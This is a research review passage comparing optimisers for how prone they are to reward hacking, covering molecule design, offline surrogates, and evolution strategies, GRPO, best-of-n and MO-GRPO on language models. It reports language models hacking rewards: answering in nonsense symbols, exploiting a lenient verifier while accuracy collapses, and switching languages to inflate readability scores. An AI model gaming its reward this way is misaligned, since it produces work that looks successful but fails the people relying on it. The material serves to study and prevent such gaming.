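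The disagreement is unsurprising given the datasets. The EGFR data had 842 molecules, of which only 40 were active, so each half contained about 20 active examples, and which ones each model saw was random. The result resembles the lucky scores in noisy archives, except that here the chance error is fixed during training, so only a model trained on other data can reveal it.

They then built two tasks on which the models did agree. In one, they paired similar molecules and split each pair between the two halves. In the other, they used forests with 200 trees instead of 100 and at least three training molecules at the end of each branch instead of one. All three optimisers now raised the control scores nearly as far as the optimisation score.

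This is good evidence that the scorer explained more of the original gap than the optimiser did, but it is not conclusive because the repeat experiment also changed the starting point. The original searches began from random molecules in a large public database, whereas the new ones began from the set-aside molecules, which resemble the training data. Some of the improvement may have come from starting where the scorer was reliable. Langevin and colleagues also acknowledge that the optimisers may have exploited some biases.

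Agreement between models did not ensure good molecules. Even on the new tasks, the fine-tuned network produced chains with sulphur-sulphur bonds and repeated rings that a medicinal chemist would reject. All three forests described molecules by the same structural features, so none of them could detect a flaw that those features missed. The paper gives examples of these molecules but no rates by optimiser, so we can't tell whether the gradient-tuned generator was more prone to producing them than the genetic algorithm.

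*Generative Deep Learning for de Novo Drug Design*, a review, also says that the reliability of such searches depends heavily on the data and models behind the scores. Physics-based scorers can have exploitable flaws too. *In Search of Beautiful Molecules* describes generators that attach long, flexible chains to a molecule because the extra contact with the protein inflates its docking score, an estimate of how well the molecule and protein fit together. The chains make the molecule harder to manufacture and less able to cross membranes.

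### Limiting search to where predictors are reliable

If a scorer fails far from its training data, designers can restrict the search to candidates near that data. *A data-driven generative strategy to avoid reward hacking in multi-objective molecular design* (Yoshizawa, Ishida and colleagues, 2025) presents DyRAMO, a method that does this for several predictors at once. The main test was to design drugs that inhibit EGFR, resist breakdown in the body and cross membranes, with a separate learned predictor for each property.

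They measured reliability by similarity. For each predictor, the program finds the training molecule that most resembles the new one, on a scale from 0 to 1. The new molecule counts as reliable for that predictor if this similarity reaches a limit, ρ. The reward is

reward = weighted geometric mean of the desirabilities of the three predicted properties, if the molecule meets all three limits; otherwise 0

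Suppose the desirabilities are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, with equal weights. The reward is about 0.80 if the molecule is similar enough to all three training sets, and 0 otherwise.

Choosing the limits is difficult because each predictor has its own training data. If the limits are strict, perhaps no molecule can satisfy all three. If they are loose, they offer no protection. DyRAMO therefore treats the limits as something to optimise:

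1. Choose a limit for each predictor.
2. Run a full molecule search with those limits.
3. Multiply a score for how strict the limits were by the average reward of the best 10% of the molecules.
4. Use Bayesian optimisation to choose the next limits, and repeat.

Each run of DyRAMO tried 40 of about 512,000 possible combinations. In the main test, it settled on limits of 0.66 for inhibition, 0.55 for stability and 0.43 for membrane permeability. Designers can also make the method stricter about the property they care about most. Prioritizing inhibition raised its average limit from 0.53 to 0.63.

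#### What the limits changed

The unconstrained search found molecules that looked nothing like known EGFR inhibitors but had excellent predictions for all three properties. Scoring by geometric mean did not prevent this, even though it gives a low score to any molecule that does badly on one property. All three predictors could be wrong about the same strange molecule. A Pareto front built from the same predictions would have given no basis for rejecting it either.

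Many of the molecules designed with limits contained a structure typical of known EGFR inhibitors, but this is partly circular because the limits forced them to resemble the training data. In a better test, Yoshizawa and colleagues removed approved EGFR drugs from the training data and ran the method again, and it designed gefitinib, one of the removed drugs. In another test, they removed 777 molecules that linked the three datasets, and the search recovered some known inhibitors among them. These results are encouraging, but they don't give a success rate, and nobody made and tested the new molecules in a laboratory.

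The predictors and the search method were the same with and without the limits, so the improvement came from restricting the search to molecules whose predictions were judged reliable. The study doesn't compare optimisers. Its one search method combined a neural network with tree search, optimised a single reward and kept no Pareto population. An evolutionary algorithm could apply the same limits by rejecting unreliable candidates. It could also use similarity as a descriptor, so that its archive kept the best molecule at each level of reliability, though someone would still have to decide how much unreliability to accept in either case.

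Yoshizawa and colleagues warn about activity cliffs, where two nearly identical molecules have very different effects, so a prediction can be wrong even for a molecule well inside the similarity limits. The method also works less well as predictors are added. With 13 properties, most of the limits it found were low, because a molecule had to resemble 13 sets of training data at once. Extra objectives can reveal more kinds of damage, but each learned objective is reliable only near its own training data.

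*Machine-guided design of cell-type-targeting cis-regulatory elements* describes using evolutionary, gradient-based and simulated-annealing methods, all with the same learned predictor, to design DNA that switches genes on in one type of cell but not in others. The paper says that deep-learning models commonly make extreme predictions for sequences very unlike their training data, and the designers guarded against such predictions with all three methods. They evidently did not expect evolution to be safe without that precaution.

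### Pareto fronts on a learned surrogate

In offline optimisation, designers have a fixed set of past results and cannot test anything new until the search ends. They usually train a surrogate, a model that predicts each objective, and optimise its predictions. Researchers can directly measure the gap between these predictions and the true values by using problems where they know the true function and hide it from the search.

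Xue, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Multi-Objective Optimization*, built a benchmark of such problems, ranging from mathematical test functions to engineering, robot control and protein design. They usually removed the best 40% of past results, so that a successful search had to improve on its data. In the standard set-up, NSGA-II evolved 256 solutions on the surrogate for 50 generations, and the researchers scored the final set on the true function.

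#### How a front collapses

One large error can ruin the whole front. If the surrogate wrongly predicts that a solution is excellent on every objective, that solution dominates the others and selection removes them. This was the most damaging hack in the earlier worked example, and it also happens in real experiments. On a four-bar truss design problem, one search ended with only two solutions, and on some other problems only one survived.

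Xue and colleagues traced the problem mainly to poor predictions for the best solutions. Training the surrogate only on the better past results restored a full front on the truss problem, though the surrogate still overestimated some solutions. But across the benchmark, the same training method left the average rank of one type of surrogate unchanged and made another's worse.

#### How much the surrogate matters

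The choice of surrogate could decide whether a search succeeded. The table gives true hypervolumes on three of the mathematical test problems. The first row is the best set already in the training data, and the other rows are the results of NSGA-II searches.

| Source of solutions | ZDT1 | ZDT4 | ZDT6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best set in the training data | 4.04 | 5.46 | 4.76 |
| One network predicting all objectives | 2.69 | 3.12 | 4.92 |
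| A separate network for each objective | 4.75 | 4.14 | 4.91 |
| Separate networks with RoMA, a method for smoother predictions | 4.87 | 3.18 | 1.77 |

On ZDT1, changing only the surrogate moved the result from far below the training data to well above it. The smoother surrogate was the best of the three on ZDT1 but by far the worst on ZDT6. On ZDT4, none of the 15 methods in the benchmark matched the training data.

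Separate networks also did better overall than a single network, with an average rank of 5.0 compared with 7.3. This may be because their errors are less correlated, so an exploit that works on one is less likely to work on the rest, but the benchmark did not test this.

Every neural-network method had a better average rank than the best designs in the training set, so searching a surrogate was usually worthwhile. But that ranking used only the best of each method's 256 solutions. When Xue and colleagues removed the better half of each final set and scored the rest, the training data had the best average rank on three of the six kinds of task: robot control, scientific design, and a group made up mostly of routing and packing problems. Testing all 256 solutions will therefore often turn up an improvement, but someone who has to pick one untested might do better to reuse an old design.

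#### Does evolution or gradient search exploit a surrogate more?

The usual method for a single objective is gradient ascent on the surrogate, according to the review *Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2025). The search starts from a known design and repeatedly changes it in the direction that most improves the prediction. The review calls inaccurate predictions beyond the training data a critical problem with this method. For several objectives, researchers mostly use evolutionary algorithms, and the same problem appears. *Offline Multi-Objective Optimization* reports that its surrogates gave overestimates, which it says are also common in single-objective work.

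Neither line of work shows which kind of search exploits a surrogate more, because the two kinds usually face different problems. Xue and colleagues did compare search methods on seven tasks. NSGA-II had the worst average rank, 3.28, against 2.64 for NSGA-III and 2.07 for MOEA/D, which splits the problem into many single-objective ones. Bayesian optimisation had the best, 2.00, but it used a different kind of surrogate. The choice of optimiser therefore matters somewhat, even among evolutionary algorithms. None of these methods used gradient ascent on the neural networks that NSGA-II searched, which is the comparison the question needs.

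Later work has concentrated on the surrogate. *Pareto-Conditioned Diffusion Models for Offline Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) says that the surrogate's accuracy fundamentally limits methods that combine one with a search algorithm. Several newer methods instead train a generative model on past designs and steer it towards better ones. *ParetoTransport* (2026) explains that designers can steer such a model while it generates, without retraining it for each new set of objectives. *ParetoPilot* (2026) uses no surrogate. It warns that simply asking the model for an extreme result can work badly, and instead moves towards better designs in gradual steps.

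#### The cost of staying close to the data

Generative models are trained to reproduce their data, which should make them less likely to produce solutions that a surrogate scores wrongly. *The Offline-Frontier Shift* (Holly, Silber and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of generative model with NSGA-II on learned surrogates, and scored both on the true functions. On eight mathematical test problems, the best evolutionary and the best generative methods had similar hypervolumes, but the evolved solutions were closer on average to the true Pareto front on all eight. On ZDT1, the average distance was 0.01 for the evolved solutions and 0.29 for the generated ones.

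Much of this difference did not show up in hypervolume, the standard measure, because dominated solutions do not change it. A set can therefore score well even if it contains many poor solutions. On ZDT2, the generative method had a slightly higher hypervolume, 5.67 against 5.57, although its solutions were over three times as far from the front.

Holly and colleagues also prove a simple limit. Let s be the average squared distance of a set of solutions from the true front, and let d measure how far the new solutions' objective values differ from those in the data. Then

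s(new solutions) ≥ s(data) − d

If the data have an average squared distance of 0.46 and d is 0.10, the new solutions cannot average less than 0.36. A method that stays close to mediocre data therefore produces mediocre designs. The evolutionary searches generally moved further from the data, and on these problems that led to better results.

The gap widened when the researchers deleted more of the best past results. As the data's average squared distance rose from 0.46 to 0.63, the average distance from the front rose from 0.11 to 0.17 for the evolved solutions and from 0.33 to 0.46 for the generated ones. These figures average over the methods of each kind, so they don't come from choosing the best method after seeing the results. But they depend on the surrogates staying fairly accurate beyond their data, which is more likely for a smooth mathematical function than for the activity of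 a drug. On ZDT4 in the benchmark by Xue and colleagues, every evolutionary search using the surrogates ended with a worse set than the one in the training data.

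## Evolution strategies against gradient reinforcement learning on language models

Work on offline design lacks a direct comparison of a gradient method and an evolutionary one optimizing the same score, but there is a small one for language models. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models with evolution strategies and with GRPO, and reported that evolution strategies were less prone to reward hacking. Their evidence is one experiment that rewarded a model only for giving short answers.

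### How evolution strategies change a model

At each step, the algorithm makes N copies of the model and adds random noise to every weight of each copy. If θ stands for the current weights, copy n has the weights θ + σεₙ. Here εₙ is a list of random numbers from a standard normal distribution, one for each weight, and σ sets the size of the noise. Each copy answers the training prompts and gets a reward Rₙ. The algorithm normalises the rewards as GRPO does, subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, to get Zₙ. It then updates the weights, with a learning rate of α:

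new θ = θ + (α / N) × (Z₁ε₁ + Z₂ε₂ + … + Z_N ε_N)

GRPO uses these scores to make each answer more or less probable, whereas evolution strategies use them to move all the model's weights towards the noise added to copies that scored well and away from the noise added to copies that scored badly. Evolution strategies then discard the copies and make new ones from the updated weights.

Qiu and colleagues found that 30 randomly altered copies were enough for evolution strategies to fine-tune a model with billions of weights. Earlier researchers used 10,000 copies or more on models with only millions of weights. On Countdown, a puzzle that asks for a formula combining some given numbers to reach a target, evolution strategies beat the gradient methods PPO and GRPO on all seven models they tried. On the largest Qwen model, evolution strategies raised accuracy from 31.2% to 66.8%, compared with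 55.1% for the better of the two gradient methods.

### The conciseness experiment

For the test of reward hacking, Qiu and colleagues used Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, which has about seven billion weights. They trained it on just two prompts. One asked for 3 + 5, and the other asked whether penguins can fly if all birds can fly and penguins are birds. The reward was

reward = −|length of the answer − length of the shortest correct answer|

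with lengths in characters. The published figures are rescaled so that 1 means a perfect match and 0 means a miss by 2,000 characters.

This score doesn't depend on whether an answer is correct, so "Tokyo" scores as well as "Paris" on a question about the capital of France. The true goal is presumably an answer that is both short and correct.

They ran each setting four times for 1,000 iterations. Both methods used 30 answers per prompt in each iteration. They then tested the models on eight new questions, sampling 20 answers to each. The table shows the settings with an average reward above 0.85, the researchers' cut-off.

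| Method | KL penalty weight | Noise σ | Mean reward (± standard deviation) | Mean KL divergence (± standard deviation) | Hacking reported? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0 | – | 0.867 ± 0.054 | 0.861 ± 0.614 | Yes |
| GRPO | 0.01 | – | 0.871 ± 0.060 | 1.354 ± 0.873 | Yes |
| GRPO | 0.0167 | – | 0.911 ± 0.038 | 1.591 ± 0.811 | No |
| GRPO | 0.0464 | – | 0.881 ± 0.062 | 1.384 ± 1.187 | No |
| Evolution strategies | None | 0.001 | 0.889 ± 0.004 | 0.274 ± 0.096 | No |
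| Evolution strategies | None | 0.0015 | 0.919 ± 0.008 | 0.813 ± 0.212 | No |

With a KL weight of 0 or 0.01, GRPO sometimes produced a model that answered in nonsense symbols. Evolution strategies had no KL penalty and, according to the paper, never produced such a model. An early online summary of the paper mentions a couple of hacks by evolution strategies, but the paper itself reports none. The abstract of the ICML 2026 version, also titled *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, still lists reduced susceptibility to reward hacking among the method's advantages.

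GRPO avoided the hack with a KL weight of only 0.0167, and its average reward was then 0.911, close to the best result for evolution strategies. The practical advantage of evolution strategies here is that they did not require a search for the right penalty. This could save a good deal of work, because Qiu and colleagues expect the best weight to differ from problem to problem.

#### How many runs were hacked?

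Qiu and colleagues left hacked models out of the averages and did not say how many there were. The figures for GRPO with a KL weight of 0 or 0.01 therefore describe only the runs that did not end in reward hacking. This may also explain why the average KL divergence rises from 0.861 to 1.591 as the weight goes from 0 to 0.0167, even though a stronger penalty should reduce it. If the hacked models had moved furthest from the original, leaving them out would lower the averages in the first two rows of the table.

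Each of those rows includes a standard deviation between runs, so at least two of its four runs must not have hacked. One or two runs therefore hacked at each setting, for a total of two to four of the eight GRPO runs. None of the eight runs at the table's two evolution strategies settings hacked. This difference is suggestive at best. If both methods were equally likely to hack, all the hacks would fall on the GRPO side about 23% of the time if there were two, and about 4% of the time if there were four.

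#### Did the methods reach the same score?

A model that answered every test question with a single symbol would miss the right length by about two characters on average, for a reward of about 0.999. The better setting for evolution strategies averaged 0.919, a miss of about 160 characters. Many of its answers had almost exactly the right length, so some long ones must have pulled the average down. Even so, evolution strategies had not reached the hack's score, and more training might have changed the result. Comparing the two methods at a reward of 0.999 would be more informative.

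The paper also gives little evidence about whether the short answers were correct. Qiu and colleagues measured the models by reward and KL divergence, using KL divergence as a stand-in for preserved behaviour because, they say, it correlates strongly with question-answering performance. A model that confidently gave short, wrong answers would count as hacked only if it also used nonsense symbols.

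Qiu and colleagues' results for GRPO may depend on their implementation. On Countdown, they reported 37.3% accuracy for evolution strategies and at most 14.8% for GRPO with the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, trained the same model on the same puzzle and got 53.0% for evolution strategies and 56.4% for GRPO. A later version of Qiu and colleagues' paper added GRPO runs with the software library Abdi and colleagues had used, but evolution strategies still did better. The disagreement is unresolved, and nobody seems to have repeated the conciseness experiment with a different implementation.

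### Does averaging over noisy copies hide hacks?

Qiu and colleagues explain their result by what each method optimises. GRPO scores the answers of one model, while evolution strategies score a group of slightly different models. They argue that slight variants of a model that hacks the reward usually don't score well, so the group as a whole scores badly.

Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, give the underlying formula. If F(θ) is the expected reward of a model with weights θ, evolution strategies try to increase

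F_σ(θ) = the average of F(θ + σε) over all random noise ε

This average smooths out narrow peaks. Suppose a hack adds 10 points to the reward but works only in a narrow range of weights centered on the current model, and only one direction in weight space matters. If the width of the range is 0.01 standard deviations of the noise, only 0.4% of the noisy copies fall inside it, and the hack adds 0.04 to the average. If the width is one standard deviation, 38% do, and the hack adds 3.8. GRPO scores the current model itself, so the hack would add the full 10 points in both cases.

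The effect is stronger when a hack depends on many directions at once. If the range is one standard deviation wide in each of ten independent directions, only about 0.007% of the copies fall inside it, and the hack adds 0.0007.

So smoothing can work, but only against narrow hacks, and it also hides honest solutions that are equally narrow. It reduces reward hacking only if hacks are generally more fragile than honest solutions.

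#### The case against

Commenters in an online discussion of the paper doubted that hacks are more fragile. Whether a behaviour counts as a hack depends on what the designers wanted, not on anything in the model or the reward function, so they saw no reason why hacks should be less likely to survive small changes to the weights. For example, the hack in this experiment is to answer every question with a symbol. This requires no knowledge, so it isn't obvious why small changes would break it.

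They also pointed out that evolution strategies estimate much the same gradient as GRPO. As σ gets smaller, F_σ approaches F, so both methods are then optimizing the same function. Any difference in what the methods learn must come from the size of the noise, how they explore, or how accurately they estimate the gradient.

A single copy that happens to find a narrow hack can also pull the model towards it. If each copy has a 0.4% chance of falling within the hack's range, there is an 11% chance at each step that at least one of 30 copies will. If one does and the other 29 score equally, its Z value is about 5.4, regardless of how many points the hack is worth. With α set to half of σ, as in this experiment, the model moves about 9% of the way towards that copy. Normalising the rewards therefore limits how far one extreme score can move the model, but GRPO also normalises its rewards, so this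 doesn't give evolution strategies an advantage.

#### How wide are the solutions that GRPO finds?

Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, provide some indirect evidence about width. They trained a model with four billion weights on Countdown. GRPO moved the weights a straight-line distance of 1.0 from their starting values. When they moved the original model gradually in the same direction, accuracy rose quickly and began to fall only after the model had passed the point where training ended.

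Their evolution strategies used noise with a standard deviation of 0.0015 in any single direction. GRPO's change was therefore nearly 700 standard deviations long, and its solution seems to be very wide in that direction. If GRPO's hacks have a similar shape, smoothing along the direction in which GRPO learned them would hardly reduce their score. But Hoy and colleagues weren't studying hacks, and hacks could still be narrow in some of the other four billion directions.

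Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their smoothing explanation still needs direct evidence. A direct test would take little compute. Researchers could add noise of the size that evolution strategies use to a model that learned to answer in symbols under GRPO, then compare how quickly its reward falls with how quickly an unhacked model's does.

#### A second explanation

The two methods also generate answers differently during training. GRPO samples each token (a word or part of a word) at random, so the model occasionally produces one with low probability. In evolution strategies, each copy of the model always chooses its most probable token. Qiu and colleagues argue that random sampling makes GRPO more likely to produce a single token that hacks the reward.

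Over 1,000 iterations with two prompts and 30 answers to each, GRPO samples 60,000 answers. If the original model answers with a nonsense symbol 0.1% of the time, about 60 of those answers would use this trick even if training never made it more common. Each time, the high reward would make the trick a little more probable. In evolution strategies, a noisy copy of the model would use the trick only if the noise made that symbol its most probable token.

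This explanation seems more convincing because it doesn't depend on hacks being narrow. If it is right, evolution strategies are slower to find rare tricks, and perhaps rare good answers too. It gives no reason to expect protection from a trick the model already uses often. Evolution strategies can find exploits, as they did in the video game Q*bert.

An experiment could distinguish between the two explanations by letting the noisy copies sample their tokens at random. If the hack appeared, choosing the most probable token had been preventing it. If it still didn't appear, smoothing would be the more likely reason.

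### KL divergence and forgetting

Qiu and colleagues also argue that evolution strategies reached a given reward with less KL divergence, which suggests that they changed the model's behaviour less. Later experiments show that this doesn't hold in general.

Hoy and colleagues trained their model on Countdown, mathematics, chemistry and yes-or-no questions about a passage, in that order, with 200 training examples for each task. They switched off GRPO's KL penalty, so neither method explicitly penalized moving away from the original model. Between tasks, they also tested general knowledge with the MMLU benchmark and instruction following with the IFEval benchmark.

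| Measure | Evolution strategies | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence on Countdown after training on it | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| KL divergence on chemistry after training on it | 1.10 | 0.07 |
| KL divergence on yes-or-no questions after training on mathematics | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| Change in MMLU after all four tasks (percentage points) | −3.7 | +0.8 |
| Change in IFEval after all four tasks (percentage points) | +2.2 | −1.3 |
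| Length of the total weight change after all four tasks | 173 | 1.84 |

In the first row, evolution strategies had slightly lower KL divergence after one task, which is consistent with Qiu and colleagues' results. The next two rows are not. For instance, training on mathematics considerably changed how the evolved model answered unrelated yes-or-no questions, while the GRPO model's answers barely changed. Evolution strategies scored worse on MMLU and better on IFEval. These results come from a single random seed, so differences of one or two points are weak evidence.

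With 300 iterations per task instead of 100, evolution strategies had the best accuracy on every task when the model was trained on that task alone. But when the model was trained on the tasks in sequence, its accuracy on the earlier ones dropped sharply, and by more than it had with 100 iterations.

#### Why evolution strategies move so far

Hoy and colleagues explain the large weight changes as a random walk. Most directions have almost no effect on the reward, so nothing stops the noise from accumulating there. For a model with d weights, the expected squared length of the change after T steps is approximately

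α²Td / N

Their settings were α = 0.00075, d = 4.02 billion and N = 30. The formula predicts a length of 86.8 after 100 steps and 173.7 after 400 steps. The measured lengths were 87.3 and 173.0. Nearly all the movement is therefore noise that the reward did not select. Qiu and colleagues had noticed the same pattern on Countdown, where the weight changes in most of their models looked much like a random walk.

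A reward hack spreads because it scores well, but the MMLU score probably fell because random changes accumulated while the training reward did not measure general knowledge. Both can leave users with a worse model, but they need different remedies. A better reward would remove the incentive for the hack, but the random walk would continue even if the reward measured the trained task perfectly. According to the formula, using more copies or fewer steps would reduce the random walk.

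#### Is forgetting inevitable?

Abdi and colleagues found a more serious problem when they trained the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model on Countdown and tested it on HellaSwag, a benchmark of everyday reasoning. Evolution strategies nearly reached their best Countdown score after about 200 iterations, but accuracy on HellaSwag kept falling after that, to about 10% below its best level. GRPO's HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable. After 500 iterations, evolution strategies had changed the weights about 1,000 times as much as GRPO had.

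Abdi and colleagues used a KL penalty with a weight of 0.001 in their GRPO runs, and they credit it with helping to keep the model close to the original. The penalty can't be the whole explanation, because GRPO also stayed close to the original in Hoy and colleagues' experiment, which had no penalty.

Ba and colleagues (August 2026) dispute that evolution strategies necessarily cause forgetting. They note that Abdi and colleagues used a small training set, one model, one training task and one benchmark, and suggest that the model had overfitted. Ba and colleagues trained three models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and tested them on five other tasks. The GRPO objective they give has no KL term.

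Evolution strategies again moved the weights much more than GRPO did, 41 to 44 times as far across four models. But average accuracy on the five other tasks, with one answer per question, was 42.4% after evolution strategies and 43.4% after GRPO, compared with 42.1% for the original models. These averages, calculated from the paper's results, show no general forgetting with either method.

The order reversed when each model had 32 attempts at a question. Averaged over the five tasks, the chance of at least one correct answer rose under evolution strategies and fell under GRPO for all three models. Ba and colleagues link this to GRPO's tendency to narrow the range of answers a model gives. The same tendency might lead a model to repeat a rewarded trick instead of trying other answers, but the study doesn't test this because its rewards checked for correct answers.

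They also reset most of the weights to their original values, keeping only the largest changes made by evolution strategies. Performance on the trained task stayed broadly stable until they had removed a very high proportion of the changes. This fits Hoy and colleagues' account, in which most of the changes to the weights have no effect on the task. It also shows that a large distance between two models' weights is poor evidence that the models behave differently.

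These studies suggest that forgetting depends on the size of the training set, the number of steps and the task. They don't support treating evolution strategies as the more conservative method. The low KL divergence in the conciseness experiment was measured with one model and two training prompts.

### Best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning

An older paper, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023), compared PPO, a gradient method, with best-of-n selection, which doesn't change the model's weights. Best-of-n selection generates n answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

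They used a large reward model in place of human judges and treated its scores as the true value. They then trained smaller reward models on its judgements and used those as proxies. This let them measure the true value as often as they liked. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, they found that the gain in true value approximately followed

best-of-n: d(a − bd)

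reinforcement learning: d(a − b ln d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. In both formulas, the true value rises to a peak and then falls, although the proxy score keeps improving. The true value peaks at d = a/(2b) for best-of-n and at d = e^(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning.

For best-of-n, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. If a were 1 and b were 0.2, the true value would peak at d = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25, or about 1,400 answers per prompt. Choosing from more answers would raise the proxy score but lower the true value.

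Best-of-n uses no gradients but still hacked the reward model, so avoiding gradients is not enough to prevent overoptimisation. Gao and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve a similar amount of optimisation, so they advised against using KL divergence to compare the amount of optimisation across methods. In Qiu and colleagues' comparison, then, a lower KL divergence at the same reward shows that evolution strategies changed the output distribution less, but not that they exploited the score less.

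Gao and colleagues' KL penalty raised the proxy score that PPO reached at a given KL divergence but did not measurably improve the true value. A small penalty did stop the hack in the conciseness experiment. But Gao and colleagues warned that their result could depend heavily on the training settings, and a reward model's errors are subtler than the switch to nonsense symbols in the conciseness experiment.

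#### Later work on best-of-n

According to *Reward Under Attack* (2026), Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models delay the decline but do not prevent it. The paper extends the analysis to reward models that score each step of a solution. Models trained on these scores earned near-perfect rewards while their accuracy on the problems stagnated, and some of the gain in reward came from changes in style.

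*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) attributes best-of-n's vulnerability to the familiar problem that learned scorers are unreliable on unusual candidates. The paper's remedy is to subtract a penalty for uncertainty:

adjusted score = predicted reward − λ × uncertainty

With λ at 1, an answer with a predicted reward of 9 and an uncertainty of 4 would rank below one with a reward of 6 and an uncertainty of 0.5. This is the same idea as restricting molecule design to compounds that resemble the training data, and it would also work with evolution strategies or GRPO.

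Which method hacks more also depends on where the scorer's errors are. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares optimising a model's weights, selecting among its outputs and revising its prompts. It shows with a small exact example that moving the error changes which behaviour each method favours. Suppose a trick appears in 0.1% of a model's answers. Best-of-16 could select it on only 1.6% of prompts, but best-of-1,000 could select it on 63%. Best-of-n never makes the trick more common in the model, whereas GRPO can reinforce it each time it appears. If a model already used the trick in half of its answers, even best-of-16 would almost always have a hacked answer to choose.

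### Testing evolution strategies on a reward with a known flaw

The conciseness reward had an obvious loophole, but Qiu and colleagues measured the true value only indirectly. A better test would use a task where a second, reliable check shows how many rewarded answers are wrong. No such test of evolution strategies appears to have been published since, though one may well exist because the literature is moving quickly.

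*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows what the test could look like. Its reward comes from a checker that accepts some incorrect answers, and a separate measure records whether each answer is correct. In one set of GRPO runs, the share of answers that the checker accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. All five random seeds showed the same pattern.

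This took very little training. Each run lasted 20 rounds, with two prompts per round and eight answers per prompt, or 320 answers in total.

Evolution strategies would probably struggle here too. More than half of the accepted answers were already wrong before GRPO began, so the model didn't need random sampling to discover the trick. Behaviour that common would probably survive small changes to the weights. If so, noisy copies that used the trick more often would score higher, and each update would move the model towards them. This is only a prediction, but it would be easy to check, and a result in favour of evolution strategies would be much stronger evidence than the conciseness experiment.

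Some researchers have run other kinds of evolutionary search on hackable rewards. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) includes a baseline that evolves written strategies using the same reward as its GRPO runs. A language model combines two strategies and alters the result, and the search keeps the highest-scoring ones. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) searches for prompts instead. The models that proposed the prompts seemed to avoid suggesting reward hacking, probably because of their safety training, so the researchers added an instruction to look for hacks.

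Neither experiment can substitute for a test of evolution strategies, which create candidates by adding random noise to the weights. Unlike random noise, a language model that writes new candidates may recognise a reward hack and either avoid it or use it deliberately.

### One reward and one final model

Even if evolution strategies hacked less than GRPO on every such test, that would be little evidence about the effect of keeping a population of trade-offs, because each run produces one model and no archive. A poor result would not count against archives either. If the one model starts to hack the reward, the researchers have no model that doesn't hack to choose instead, unless they saved an earlier version.

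The conciseness experiment also used only one score. A second score for correct answers would have exposed the nonsense symbols immediately. Either method could have used both scores, since GRPO can train on several rewards at once and evolution strategies can use a weighted sum of the scores.

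## Several rewards at once: one policy against an evolved front

Adding a second reward can create a new way to hack. GRPO needs one number per answer, so training on several rewards usually means adding them together and then normalising the totals within each group of answers. The model can then raise the total by improving whichever reward affects it most and neglecting the others.

Evolutionary multi-objective methods compare candidates on separate scores, so they don't need to add the scores up during the search. If they have an advantage over gradient fine-tuning, it should appear when there are multiple rewards. But researchers have found several ways to fix the problems with summing rewards, and whoever picks a model from an evolved front often adds the scores up anyway.

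### When one reward drowns out another

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, calculated how strongly each reward influences a GRPO update. For uncorrelated rewards and a very large group of answers, the correlation between reward i and the advantage is

correlation = σᵢ / σ

where σᵢ is the standard deviation of that reward and σ is the standard deviation of the total. If two rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, the total has one of √26, or about 5.1. The correlations are then about 0.20 and 0.98, so the update follows the second reward almost completely.

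Suppose a model produces four translations of a sentence, and readability scores vary much more than accuracy scores.

| Translation | Accuracy | Readability | Advantage, adding first | Advantage, normalising each reward first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | −0.9 | 0.4 |
| B | 3 | 10 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| C | 3 | 0 | −1.1 | −1.0 |
| D | 2 | 10 | 0.9 | −0.4 |

If GRPO adds the rewards before normalizing them, it makes D, the least accurate translation, more likely and A, the most accurate, less likely. The last column comes from MO-GRPO, which subtracts each reward's group mean, divides by that reward's standard deviation, and then adds the results. This reverses the signs for A and D, making A more likely and D less likely. Multiplying every readability score by 100 would not change the result. With K uncorrelated rewards, each has a correlation of 1/√K with the advantage, or 0.71 for two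 rewards.

Ichihara and colleagues trained small language models to translate English into Japanese. One reward was BLEURT, a learned measure of translation quality, and the other was jReadability, which scores how easy Japanese text is to read. A language model not used in training then compared each translation with the untuned model's. These are the results for a Llama model with three billion weights.

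| Model | BLEURT | jReadability | Preferred by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50.0% |
| GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

The GRPO model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese. One of its English outputs scored 0.99 for readability. When the researchers trained the same model to translate into Chinese, 68.7% of its outputs after GRPO were not in Chinese, compared with 14.7% before training and 5.6% after MO-GRPO.

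The readability scorers were flawed too, since they rewarded text in the wrong language. Adding a large penalty for non-Chinese text cut GRPO's share of such outputs to 1.2%. The judge then preferred GRPO's translations over those of the untuned model in 71.5% of comparisons, close to MO-GRPO's 74.0%. So repairing the score worked about as well as normalising it, but the designers had to know about the exploit first.

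Normalisation can also prevent learning. In another experiment, one reward came from a reward model that tends to prefer long answers, and the other favoured answers close to a reference length. MO-GRPO barely changed a Qwen model, whose scores moved from 5.55 and 0.42 before training to 5.51 and 0.44 after. Ichihara and colleagues consider this the right outcome when two important rewards conflict. It is safer than sacrificing one of them, but a user would gain little from the training.

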